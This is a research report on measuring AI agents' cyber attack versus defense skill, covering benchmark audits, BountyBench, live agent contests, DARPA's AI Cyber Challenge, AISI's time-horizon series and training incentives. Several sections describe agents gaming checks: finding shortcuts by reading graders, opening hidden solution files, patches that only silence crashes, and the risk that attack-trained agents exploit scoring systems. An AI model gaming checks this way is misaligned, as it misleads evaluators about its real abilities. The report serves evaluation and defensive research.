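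*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* reports that designers usually accept a repaired check when the recorded shortcut fails and a reference solution passes. That is equivalent to accepting a security patch after replaying one PoC and running one test, which let many wrong patches through on PatchBench. Some checks can't be repaired. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, a common security precaution, but in the test environment the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

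### Auditing a cyber check

The following procedure combines these methods.

1. **Write down what the check observes.** For a flag, that is a matching string. For a patch, it may be that one input no longer causes a crash. Then list the ways an agent could produce the same observation without the intended work.
2. **Confirm that the task works.** A correct solution should pass, an empty submission should fail, and the agent should be able to reach the target.
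3. **Remove the answers.** Block the network, cut off the version history and clear the caches. Generate a new flag for every run. For patches, Shen and colleagues changed the surrounding code so that the published fix no longer applied.
4. **Have several models search for shortcuts, and let them read the check.** In one KernelBench task, agents that could read the check found a trick that never turned up in 49 attempts without it.
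5. **Plant markers in files the agent shouldn't open.** *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this with hidden solutions and tests. A marker that turns up in a run proves that the agent opened the file. If none turns up, the agent may have used another route, so the resulting rate is a minimum.
6. **Read whole runs, including successful ones.** *BenchShield* (2026) found that agents do legitimate work before they turn to a shortcut, so inspecting only the starting state or the final answer misses it. If 2% of runs contain a shortcut, a reviewer who reads 50 random runs has a 36% chance of seeing none. With 150 runs, the chance is 5%. NIST suggests AI tools for this reading because spot checks may miss rare cases.
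7. **Decide beforehand what counts.** *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an attempt only if the agent carried out an action whose commands show its purpose, and people check each finding by hand. Blocked attempts count too, since they reveal what the agent was trying to do.
8. **Test every repair with new shortcuts and varied honest solutions,** and report both error rates. Repeat the audit during training.

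### Which side's checks are easier to game

None of these studies audited attack and defense checks with the same models and methods. The 16.2% for flags is a share of successes on public challenges, while the 2% for Xiaomi's coding tasks is a share of all attempts in cleaned environments, so the two figures aren't comparable.

Leaked answers affect both attack and defense tasks, but they are easier to remove from attack tasks. A program can generate a new flag for each run, whereas removing leaks from patching tasks required Shen and colleagues to move each bug into newer code and write a reference patch by hand. If an agent can read a secret only by breaking in, a matching flag proves that it broke in, though perhaps through a different flaw from the one intended. A patch that only silences the crash passes a PoC replay even when no answers have leaked. On this evidence, patch checks are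 easier to game than flag checks.

Attack tasks carry a different risk because training an agent to break into systems also teaches it to find routes that a designer overlooked, and it could use that skill on the scoring system. An agent trained to repair code gets less practice at this. Designers of attack tasks should therefore keep the scoring program and its data on a separate machine that the agent can't reach, even if the check only compares two strings.

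## Comparing measured AI progress in attack and defense

Attack and defense scores usually come from different models tested on different tasks. If one model writes exploits for 20% of the flaws in one collection and another model repairs 60% of the flaws in a second collection, these scores don't show whether AI is further ahead in attack or defense.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison changes only the side the agent is on. Five conditions follow from that, and a claim about progress adds a sixth.

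1. Both sides work on the same systems and, where possible, the same flaws.
2. Both use the same model with equally suitable tools at the same date.
3. Both get the same budget and comparable information.
4. The two checks are about equally strict, and somebody has measured their errors.
5. People have done both tasks, so that the scores can be read against human effort. If experts need ten minutes to repair a flaw and a day to exploit it, a model that scores 60% on both isn't equally skilled at both.
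6. The same test runs again later with newer models.

None of the studies below meets all six.

### Three tasks on the same 25 systems

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) best meets the first condition. It covers 25 real software systems containing 40 vulnerabilities, for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. There are three tasks for each vulnerability.

- **Detect.** The agent gets the system and must write an exploit for any flaw it finds. The exploit passes if it disrupts the system, for example by making the server unavailable, or if it works now but fails once the researchers repair one of the known flaws.
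- **Exploit.** The agent also gets the report on one flaw. Its exploit must have a specified effect on the flawed system and fail on the repaired one.
- **Patch.** The agent gets a description of the flaw and changes the code. The researchers' own exploit must then fail, while tests of the code and checks on the server and database must still pass.

Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. The researchers ran two of the models in both a commercial coding agent and a simpler agent they had built. On average, the agents detected 4% of the flaws, exploited 47% and patched 63%. The best scores were 12.5%, 67.5% and 90%, respectively. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the pattern across the three tasks is still informative.

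| Model | Coding agent: exploit | Coding agent: patch | Simpler agent: exploit | Simpler agent: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.5% | 90.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% | 67.5% | 60.0% |

The software around the model raised o3's patching score by 55 percentage points and changed whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher at exploiting or patching. The five simpler agents averaged 47.5% for exploiting and 48% for patching, so almost all of the defensive lead came from the three coding agents.

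Zhang, Ji and colleagues suggest that tools for reading and editing files help an agent patch but help little with exploits. Safety refusals may have widened the gap, because a model is more likely to refuse to attack a system than to repair it. With o3, OpenAI's coding agent refused 14.1% of the time and the simpler agent 0.4%.

Some of the repairs were also very small. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, a user could delete another organization's project. One successful patch added a condition to one line of code. An agent attacking the same flaw had to write a working program that logged in and deleted the right project. No human timings show how much harder the attack is.

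The patch check was also more lenient than the exploit check, and the researchers acknowledge that an accepted patch may leave part of the flaw in place or break something else. In the AI Cyber Challenge study, experts rejected 38% of the Claude Code patches that had passed a similar check. If the same share of Claude Code's accepted patches were wrong here, its patch score would fall from 87.5% to about 54%, slightly below its 57.5% for exploits. This correction is only an illustration, because the two studies used different flaws.

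The low detection scores understate what agents can find, because an agent that finds a real flaw outside the researchers' list gets no credit unless its exploit disrupts the system. Telling agents what category of weakness to look for raised the total bounty value of the flaws they detected from $9,700 to $18,705.

### Twenty-three live contests

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 contests in which two teams of AI agents received identical vulnerable machines. On each team, one agent defended its own machine while another attacked the opponent's. All 46 attacks and 46 defenses used Claude Sonnet 4 and had a 15-minute limit.

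| Criterion | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defender patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched and kept all services available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |
| Attacker captured an ordinary user's flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacker captured the administrator's flag | 1 | 2.2% |

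The first two rows favor defense, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the two sides were equal. But 14 of the 25 defenders who patched something failed to keep every service available throughout. Defenders often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When Balassone and colleagues required full availability, the defenders' rate fell to 23.9%, and to 15.2% when they also required that nobody break in. Neither figure differs significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

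The researchers describe this as near-parity, but 46 attempts per side are too few to establish that. For initial access versus patching with full availability, the 95% interval runs from a 14-point lead for defenders to a 22-point lead for attackers.

They also tightened only the defenders' criterion. Initial access is an early step in an intrusion, just as a patch that takes a service down is an incomplete defense. If an attack counts only when it captures a flag, the defenders are ahead again, with a success rate of 23.9% to the attackers' 13.0%, though chance could easily produce a gap of eleven successes to six. The result therefore depends on how strictly one defines success for each side.

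The two sides also started with unequal access, since defenders had an administrator's login to their machine and attackers had only a network address. The 15-minute limit probably hurt attackers more, because an intrusion takes several steps. The strictest criterion for defense partly measures the attacking agent, because a defender can avoid a break-in when its opponent is weak.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

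DARPA's competition compares how well systems find and repair the same flaws. According to Zhang, Park and colleagues, the seven systems in the 2025 final worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for calls to language models. The scored projects contained 63 vulnerabilities.

*ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, reports that the system found 43 of the vulnerabilities (68%), produced plausible patches for 42 (67%), and received credit for 31 correct patches (49%). Repair therefore trailed discovery by one percentage point if all plausible patches count, and by 19 points if only correct ones do.

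Some of the eleven plausible patches that received no credit may have been correct. The later expert audit found an error rate of 16% for this system, which with 31 correct patches implies about 37 judged patches, six of them wrong. The organizers didn't publish their verdicts on individual patches, so outsiders can't tell what happened to the other five.

The scoring encouraged teams to work on repair. A patch earned three to six points, while an input that triggered a flaw earned only one or two. The penalty for wrong submissions was small, since a system that was right half the time lost only 6% of its points on a project.

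The 2024 semifinal and the 2025 final are much harder to compare, because the organizers changed the patch rule. In 2024 a system had to trigger a flaw itself before it could get credit for repairing it. In 2025 the organizers tested each patch against all the teams' inputs. Suppose a system can trigger 40% of the flaws and repair 60%, and the two abilities are independent. The 2024 rule would credit it with repairing 24% and the 2025 rule with 60%, although its skill is the same. A rise in the patching rate between the two rounds therefore can't be read as progress in repair without correcting for the rule change.

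Discovery rates don't have that problem, because in both years an input that triggers the flaw proves it was found. But the 2024 round had 42 teams in a restricted test environment, while the seven finalists had their own budgets and infrastructure. Even a rise in discovery rates would therefore reflect both better AI and better conditions.

### The paired results

The table lists these results alongside two pairs from 2026. The 2026 pairs use Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro for attack and GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex agent for defense, and the two models were tested on different flaws.

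| Test | Attack or discovery | Strictness of the check | Defense | Strictness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, coding agents, 2025 | Exploit: 46% | High: specified effect, and failure on the repaired system | Patch: 89% | Medium: one exploit plus tests |
| BountyBench, simpler agents, 2025 | Exploit: 47.5% | High, as above | Patch: 48% | Medium, as above |
| Live contests, 2025 | Initial access: 28% | Medium: first step only | Any patch: 54% | Low: service may go down |
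| Live contests, 2025 | User flag: 13% | High | Patch with services available: 24% | Medium: other flaws may remain |
| AI Cyber Challenge, winner, 2025 | Flaw found: 68% | High: input triggers the flaw | Plausible patch: 67% | Low to medium: automatic tests |
| AI Cyber Challenge, winner, 2025 | Flaw found: 68% | High, as above | Correct patch: 49% | High: people inspected patches |
| CyberGym and SEC-bench, 2026 | Bug reproduced: 94% | Medium: crash matches | Patch: 97% | Low: one PoC |
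| ExploitGym and PatchBench, 2026 | Exploit: 18% | High: flag behind a permission barrier | Patch: 59% | High: many inputs, outputs and tests |

Scores for both attack and defense fall when the check or the goal becomes stricter. Defense looks better than attack in most rows, often because its check is weaker. The table therefore doesn't support the idea that models are already much better at attack, but it can't show that they are better at defense either. Each row records a single moment, so the table compares skill levels, not rates of progress.

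### The attack series

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best-known series of measurements of AI progress in attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses the time horizon, which is how long a task, in skilled-human time, a model can complete at a stated success rate.

AISI's researchers give every task in a fixed collection the time that an expert would need. They timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. From a model's results on short and long tasks, they calculate the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. They then fit a curve to the best model at each date,

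H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d),

where *d* is the doubling time. In November 2025 they estimated *d* at 8 months, which means that the horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year. In February 2026 their estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold in a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then came out well above both trends, and AISI doesn't know whether they belong to a new, faster one.

The February figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The most recent part of the series is much less certain. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the collection can't show at what task length it would start to fail. The token limit also understates what the models can do, but without it their success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

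AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 on software tasks from METR, a testing organization. AI has thus improved at ordinary software work, including finding and fixing bugs, about as fast as at AISI's attack tasks. Software engineering is only a proxy for cyber defense, but it is the closest one with a long series of measurements, and its pace gives no sign that AI is improving faster at attack than at defense.

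Models have also progressed rapidly on AISI's cyber ranges, although the ranges leave out much that a real attacker would face. A run counts here only if the model completed the whole attack.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
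| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The table leaves out a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, which an infrastructure fault cut short. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy tests, so the public versions would do worse. Mathur adds that the median cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Success rates don't show this progress because both models succeeded every time.

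CyberGym scores rose steeply too. The best result that Zhuo and colleagues listed in February 2026 was 28.9%. Later in 2026, GPT-5.5 reached 84.5% on a 200-task sample with the help of a trained planner, and Xiaomi's two models scored 94% and 95% in September. These scores aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different samples and agent software, and Xiaomi had corrected the environments and trained its models on this kind of task. Those differences probably don't explain a rise of more than 60 points, but they rule out calculating a growth rate from these scores.

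RAND's study includes a human baseline. Sperisen and colleagues had earlier given novices and technical users eight hours to solve capture-the-flag challenges with chatbots from August 2025, and the participants almost never solved the harder ones. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which solved each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The study can't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools, because both had changed, and an agent runs commands itself while a chatbot only advises a person. The researchers also point out that tests of attack alone don't measure what AI does for defenders.

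Scores on many of these tests are close to the maximum. In Irregular's individual challenges, the score for vulnerability research and exploitation rose from 85% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A test with a score of 100% can't measure further improvement, so future comparisons that rely on it would understate progress in attack.

### The missing defense series

No comparable series for defense, with a fixed set of tasks, human completion times and results for successive models over several years, seems to have been published by November 2026. Some shorter series exist. Scores on 112 past bugs rose from 44% to 61% between two Anthropic models, and success at proving existing Dafny code correct rose from 68% to 89%. Neither series includes human times, and each measures one narrow skill.

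In February 2026 Zhuo and colleagues noted that defensive benchmarks didn't cover finding flaws in whole projects or analyzing their root causes. PatchBench has since partly covered root-cause analysis, but it has tested agents at only one point in time.

The lack of a series for defense doesn't show that defense has stood still or fallen behind. AISI measures dangerous capabilities to warn governments, so it had a reason to start with attack whatever the state of defense. The 4.7-month doubling time for attack doesn't prove that attack is outrunning defense, because nobody has measured the rate for defense. The lack of a series does fit the claim that defensive tasks are harder to check, since a series needs a strict check for every task, but a lack of interest or money would explain it just as well.

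Counts of real attacks can't show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that a rise in attacks could come from AI or from better detection, and it leaves the question open.

### How a weak patch check would distort a defense series

Someone could build a defense series quickly by giving successive models the same bugs and replaying the original PoC against each patch. The result would be misleading. If *s* is the share of tasks that a model truly repairs and *a* the check's false-accept rate, the measured score is

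m = s + a(1 − s).

Shen and colleagues ran a weaker and a stronger model from each of three companies in the same agent software, so their PatchBench results show how *m* and *s* change as models improve.

| Models | Original PoC | All checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% to 98.1% | 42.3% to 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9% to 93.0% | 38.0% to 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.7% to 77.9% | 31.5% to 44.1% |

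The replay overstates every model's performance, but it can understate or overstate the progress between models. If *a* stays constant, the measured gain is only (1 − *a*) times the real gain. This is roughly what happened with the two GPT models, where *a* was already above 90% and a real gain of 16 points appeared as 2. If the stronger model is also better at stopping the crash without repairing the flaw, *a* rises and the replay can exaggerate the gain. Between the two Gemini models, *a* rose from 38% to 60%, and a real gain of 13 points appeared as 20.

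False accepts would distort a time horizon even more. At PatchBench's average false-accept rate of 69%, a model needs to repair only 35% of tasks of a given length to reach a measured success rate of 80% (0.35 + 0.69 × 0.65 ≈ 0.80). Its measured 80% horizon would then be the length of tasks it repairs about a third of the time, which is much longer than its true 80% horizon. At Codex's false-accept rate of 93%, the measured success rate would never fall below 80%, however long the tasks, so the horizon would be infinite.

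A fair series of defense measurements would therefore need checks as strict as PatchBench's, the time experts take to make each repair, and a fixed budget. AISI could also get comparable figures for attack and defense by testing both on one network. It plans to add active defenses to its ranges. If AI agents ran those defenses, AISI could score the attacker by what it reached and the defender by what it protected while people kept working on the network.

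## Whether clearer rewards make attack skills improve faster

Even if a defense series were as strict as AISI's attack series, comparing the two would show only which side improves faster, not why. Saghir makes a causal claim, that offensive capability will grow faster if offense has the tighter learning loop. It assumes that developers train on attack tasks because the checks are good, that this training adds much more than general progress does, and that defenders get little benefit from it.

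### What developers say they train on

Xiaomi has published the most detail. *MiMo-V2.6* describes one cyber task in its RL training, reproducing known bugs, which the engineers chose because it has a supply of confirmed cases and is easy to check. Its account of the cyber tasks doesn't mention detecting intruders or repairing vulnerabilities. Xiaomi does train its models to repair code, but as ordinary software work checked by tests. This training raised the larger model's score on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, from 58.4 to 72.6, so developers can also get large gains from training on tasks similar to defenders' work.

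OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls the model the first the company has "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", a skill that both attackers and defenders need. The announcement doesn't describe the tasks or rewards used in that training.

These statements support the first assumption for Xiaomi but don't settle it for OpenAI. Anthropic gives a different account of the model best known for its attack skills.

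### Where Mythos Preview's skills came from

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have its cyber skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say also made the model better at patching.

A month before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

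Four days after the announcement, Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, offered a rival explanation. Beren, who also trains language models, suspects that Anthropic had for the first time included many cyber tasks in a model's RL training. The post labels this as speculation without inside information and gives several reasons:

- Attack tasks suit RL very well, because there is plenty of open-source software to practice on and recognizing a successful attack is much easier than carrying one out.
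- Anthropic already had the software to run coding agents in training, and its safety tests had given it cyber environments that it could easily convert into training tasks.
- Mythos Preview improved most in cyber, substantially in software engineering and less in most other areas. Beren expects larger models to bring broad, modest gains, and thinks a spike in one skill usually comes from targeted training.

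The uneven scores are the best evidence for this view, but general progress can also make some scores rise much faster than others. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time succeeds in 0.6% of its attempts. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 60%. Its score on a test of whole exploits would rise a hundredfold, while its score on a test of single steps would less than double.

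The two accounts may also be closer than they look. Anthropic could have included some security tasks in its general coding training without "explicitly" training for exploits. Beren supposes that the training covered both defense and attack.

Comparing companies doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. The two companies could have reached the same level through general progress, but Beren would also expect this result if both had trained on cyber tasks.

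### OpenAI's models before and after direct training

By OpenAI's account, its models' cyber skill rose sharply before the company trained any of them directly on vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) reports a jump on one of its main cyber tests with each of GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, and links these jumps to general improvements in its models.

The next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had the direct training. The table compares the two, using the launch announcement and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

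| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability research and exploitation (Irregular) | 75% | 72% |
| Evasion (Irregular) | 52% | 53% |
| Network attack simulation (Irregular) | 68% | 86% |
| Flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 87% | 90% |
| Attack scenarios in OpenAI's cyber range | 53% | 80% |
| General command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 64.0% | 77.3% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 56.4% | 56.8% |

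Vulnerability research didn't improve at all, though it should have improved most if direct training had helped most with the skill it targeted. The large gains came in long, multi-step operations, and general command-line work improved too, which suggests that the model had become a better agent overall.

This is weak evidence, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models and doesn't say how much direct training it did. Irregular also ran the models in different agent software. The cyber range has only 15 scenarios, and a model passes a scenario if any of 16 attempts succeeds. The newer model passed five scenarios that the older model failed, and failed one that the older model passed. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five.

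OpenAI's two documents give different impressions of the capture-the-flag results. The announcement shows a rise from 67.4% to 77.6%, while the system card reports no material change on professional-level challenges. One possible reason is that the system card counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. A model whose success rate per attempt rises from 20% to 30% would improve only from 93% to 99% on that measure.

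All three of OpenAI's own cyber benchmarks measure attack. They can't show whether training on vulnerabilities also made the model better at repairing them.

### How far skills carry over

In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks where developers can grade answers automatically beyond math and coding, and how much the skills learned on automatically graded tasks will carry over to other tasks. If they carry over well, training on attack or coding tasks could also improve defensive work that nobody can check easily.

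Toner sees some spillover to other tasks. Models trained on math and code learned to notice mistakes, go back and try again, and to break a problem into parts. Both habits should help in investigating an alert. Toner guesses that automatic checks will cover a small share of what people want from AI, but that training with them will let models learn many other tasks from small, hand-made sets of examples, perhaps hundreds or thousands per task.

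If training needed only one round of expert review, defense skills would be more affordable to train. Experts can't review 1,000 patches at every training step, but a developer could easily pay them to review that many once. A single round of review would help less with intrusion detection, because experts can't label an attack that left no trace in the logs they have.

Newer results are mixed. Later models did better than earlier ones in Microsoft's threat detection agent and on the investigation questions by Wu, Velazco and colleagues, although both tasks are hard to check on real networks. Outsiders can't tell whether these gains spilled over from training on other tasks, because the companies that made the models may have trained them on tasks like these two.

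Xiaomi's models also improved at web design, which has no simple test of quality. But the engineers trained them on design tasks, using language models to grade the results against a list of criteria and compare them with each other. This answers Toner's first question by extending automatic grading to another field, but it provides little evidence about spillover.

Xiaomi's two models did about equally well at reproducing bugs, which they had trained on, but the larger one solved about three times as many exploit tasks. Practice at triggering bugs evidently didn't improve the smaller model's exploit skills to the same degree, so general ability probably matters a good deal for the harder task. However, both models scored close to the maximum on bug reproduction, which may hide a difference between them there.

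Gains in other attack skills have hardly spilled over to evasion. Four models from GPT-5.2-Codex to GPT-6 Astra all scored between 51% and 53% on Irregular's evasion challenges. Irregular may have changed the challenges in that time, but its scores for other attack skills rose a great deal. Irregular scores evasion by whether the agent retrieves a hidden flag, so this skill had a clear check too. Developers may not have trained on it, since they have good reasons not to teach a model to hide.

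### Training is a choice

Clear checks make some skills easier to train, but developers still decide what to train. Xiaomi gave only a small part of each training batch to cyber tasks, even though they have a nearly ideal check. Anthropic says in *Claude Opus 4.7* that it experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cyber capabilities relative to its other skills. Opus 4.7 is less capable at cyber than Mythos Preview, but also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the experiment worked. In the study by Le and colleagues, Opus 4.7 still repaired more vulnerabilities than two older Anthropic models.

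Developers can also build checks for behavior that previously had none. OpenAI's coding models tended to undo changes that users made while the models were working. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the company added a simulated user that made conflicting edits during RL, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Simulated employees could be used in the same way to train a network defender.

Withers argues that decisions about research and deployment can shape the balance between attack and defense, and wants governments to fund AI research that favors defense. Competition may favor attack instead. Beren worries that cyberattacks could become a general benchmark on which laboratories compete, and a company that wants to raise its scores quickly will choose tasks that already have checks and data.

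Defenders can also benefit directly from attack training by running the trained models on their own code. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* notes that a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" can be used to fix the code or to break into it. The company therefore gives defenders access to its most capable models first. Anthropic (2026) has extended Project Glasswing to three levels of access for security teams.

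Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, which people feared would help attackers but which became a standard defensive tool. They expect language models to favor defenders in the end, though attackers may gain in the short term. The comparison works well for finding flaws, but repairs are slower, as the many unpatched findings from Anthropic's scans of open-source software show. Training models on attack tasks can shift the defender's bottleneck to repair, and the checks on repairs are weak.

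Some defenses don't need a trained defender. Languages such as Rust and Java rule out most memory errors by design. Sanitizers confirm these errors more reliably than any other flaw, so moving software to these languages removes many of the targets that suit attack training best. However, programmers can switch off the protection for parts of a program. Mythos Preview found a memory error in such a part of a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but didn't manage to build a working exploit.

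### Three explanations for a lead

If a fair series of measurements showed attack skills improving faster than defense skills, clearer rewards could be the reason, but so could more training data or tests that favor attack.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Clearer rewards | Tasks with better checks improve faster on both sides. A stricter check speeds up learning even on the same bugs. |
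| More data | Progress follows the number of prepared cases. The lead shrinks when both sides train on equally many. |
| Measurement that favors attack | The lead shrinks or disappears when both sides face equally strict tests on the same systems. |

If clearer rewards make skills improve faster, evasion should lag behind other attack skills, and it does. Defensive tasks with exact checks should also improve quickly, as proving existing Dafny code correct did. Both results could have other causes, since models may not be trained on evasion and proofs benefit from the heavy investment in math.

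The data explanation works better for some defensive tasks than for others. Many confirmed bugs in OSS-Fuzz come with the developers' fix, so one bug can provide both an attack task (trigger it) and a defense task (repair it). A shortage of cases therefore can't easily explain slow progress in patching, but it could well explain slow progress in intrusion detection, where companies keep their logs private.

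Evaluators do clearly measure attack more than defense. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, first by questioning chat models, then with capture-the-flag challenges and simulated attacks. OpenAI's safety framework likewise focuses on how much harm a model could do. These tests can reveal rapid progress in attack but would miss equally rapid progress in defense.

Gains in general ability could also improve attack and defense skills together, in which case attack may have no lead to explain. Doubling times are similar for AISI's attack tasks and METR's software tasks, which is consistent with this.

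### An experiment to separate them

Researchers could test the explanations by training copies of one model on the same bugs, with the same number of attempts and computing budget. Five groups would be enough.

| Group | Training task | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reproduce the bug | Type and place of the crash must match |
| B | Reproduce the bug | Any crash passes |
| C | Repair the bug | The original PoC must fail |
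| D | Repair the bug | Many PoCs must fail, and behavior on harmless inputs must stay the same |
| E | General coding | Ordinary tests |

Each group would train once on 500 bugs and once on 5,000, to measure the effect of the amount of data. The researchers would then score every group on both attack and repair, using projects that no group had seen and bugs found after the model's original training data ended. An attack would count only if it retrieved a secret behind a permission barrier, and a repair only if it passed checks as strict as PatchBench's. Because attack and repair differ in difficulty, the researchers should express gains as the change in how long a task the model can complete, measured by the time an expert would need.

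If clear rewards drive progress, group A should learn more than B, and D more than C. If data matters most, the larger training set should produce the largest gains, whichever check the group used. If earlier measurements favored attack, A should gain no more in attack than D gains in repair. If E keeps up with the others, general coding skill explains most of the progress. Testing every group on both tasks would also show how much a model trained to trigger bugs learns about repairing them.

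To reliably detect a difference between success rates of 40% and 50%, the researchers would need about 390 unseen tasks for each side, but PatchBench has only 213. Results also vary between training runs, so each combination should run at least three times, for a total of at least 30 runs. Normann and colleagues trained their small model for an estimated $121. At that price, 30 runs would cost about $3,600, but the total would probably be higher because large C projects take longer to build and run.

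Some published studies cover parts of this experiment. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis compared rewards for simulated network defenders, Normann and colleagues compared them for an attacking agent, and *Antares* applied RL with an exact check to locating flaws, a defensive task. None of the three trained attackers and defenders on matched tasks. A developer like Xiaomi already has the bugs, the crash check and a system that trains on coding and cyber tasks together. The strict repair tests would take the most work, because someone has to write a reference patch by hand for each task.
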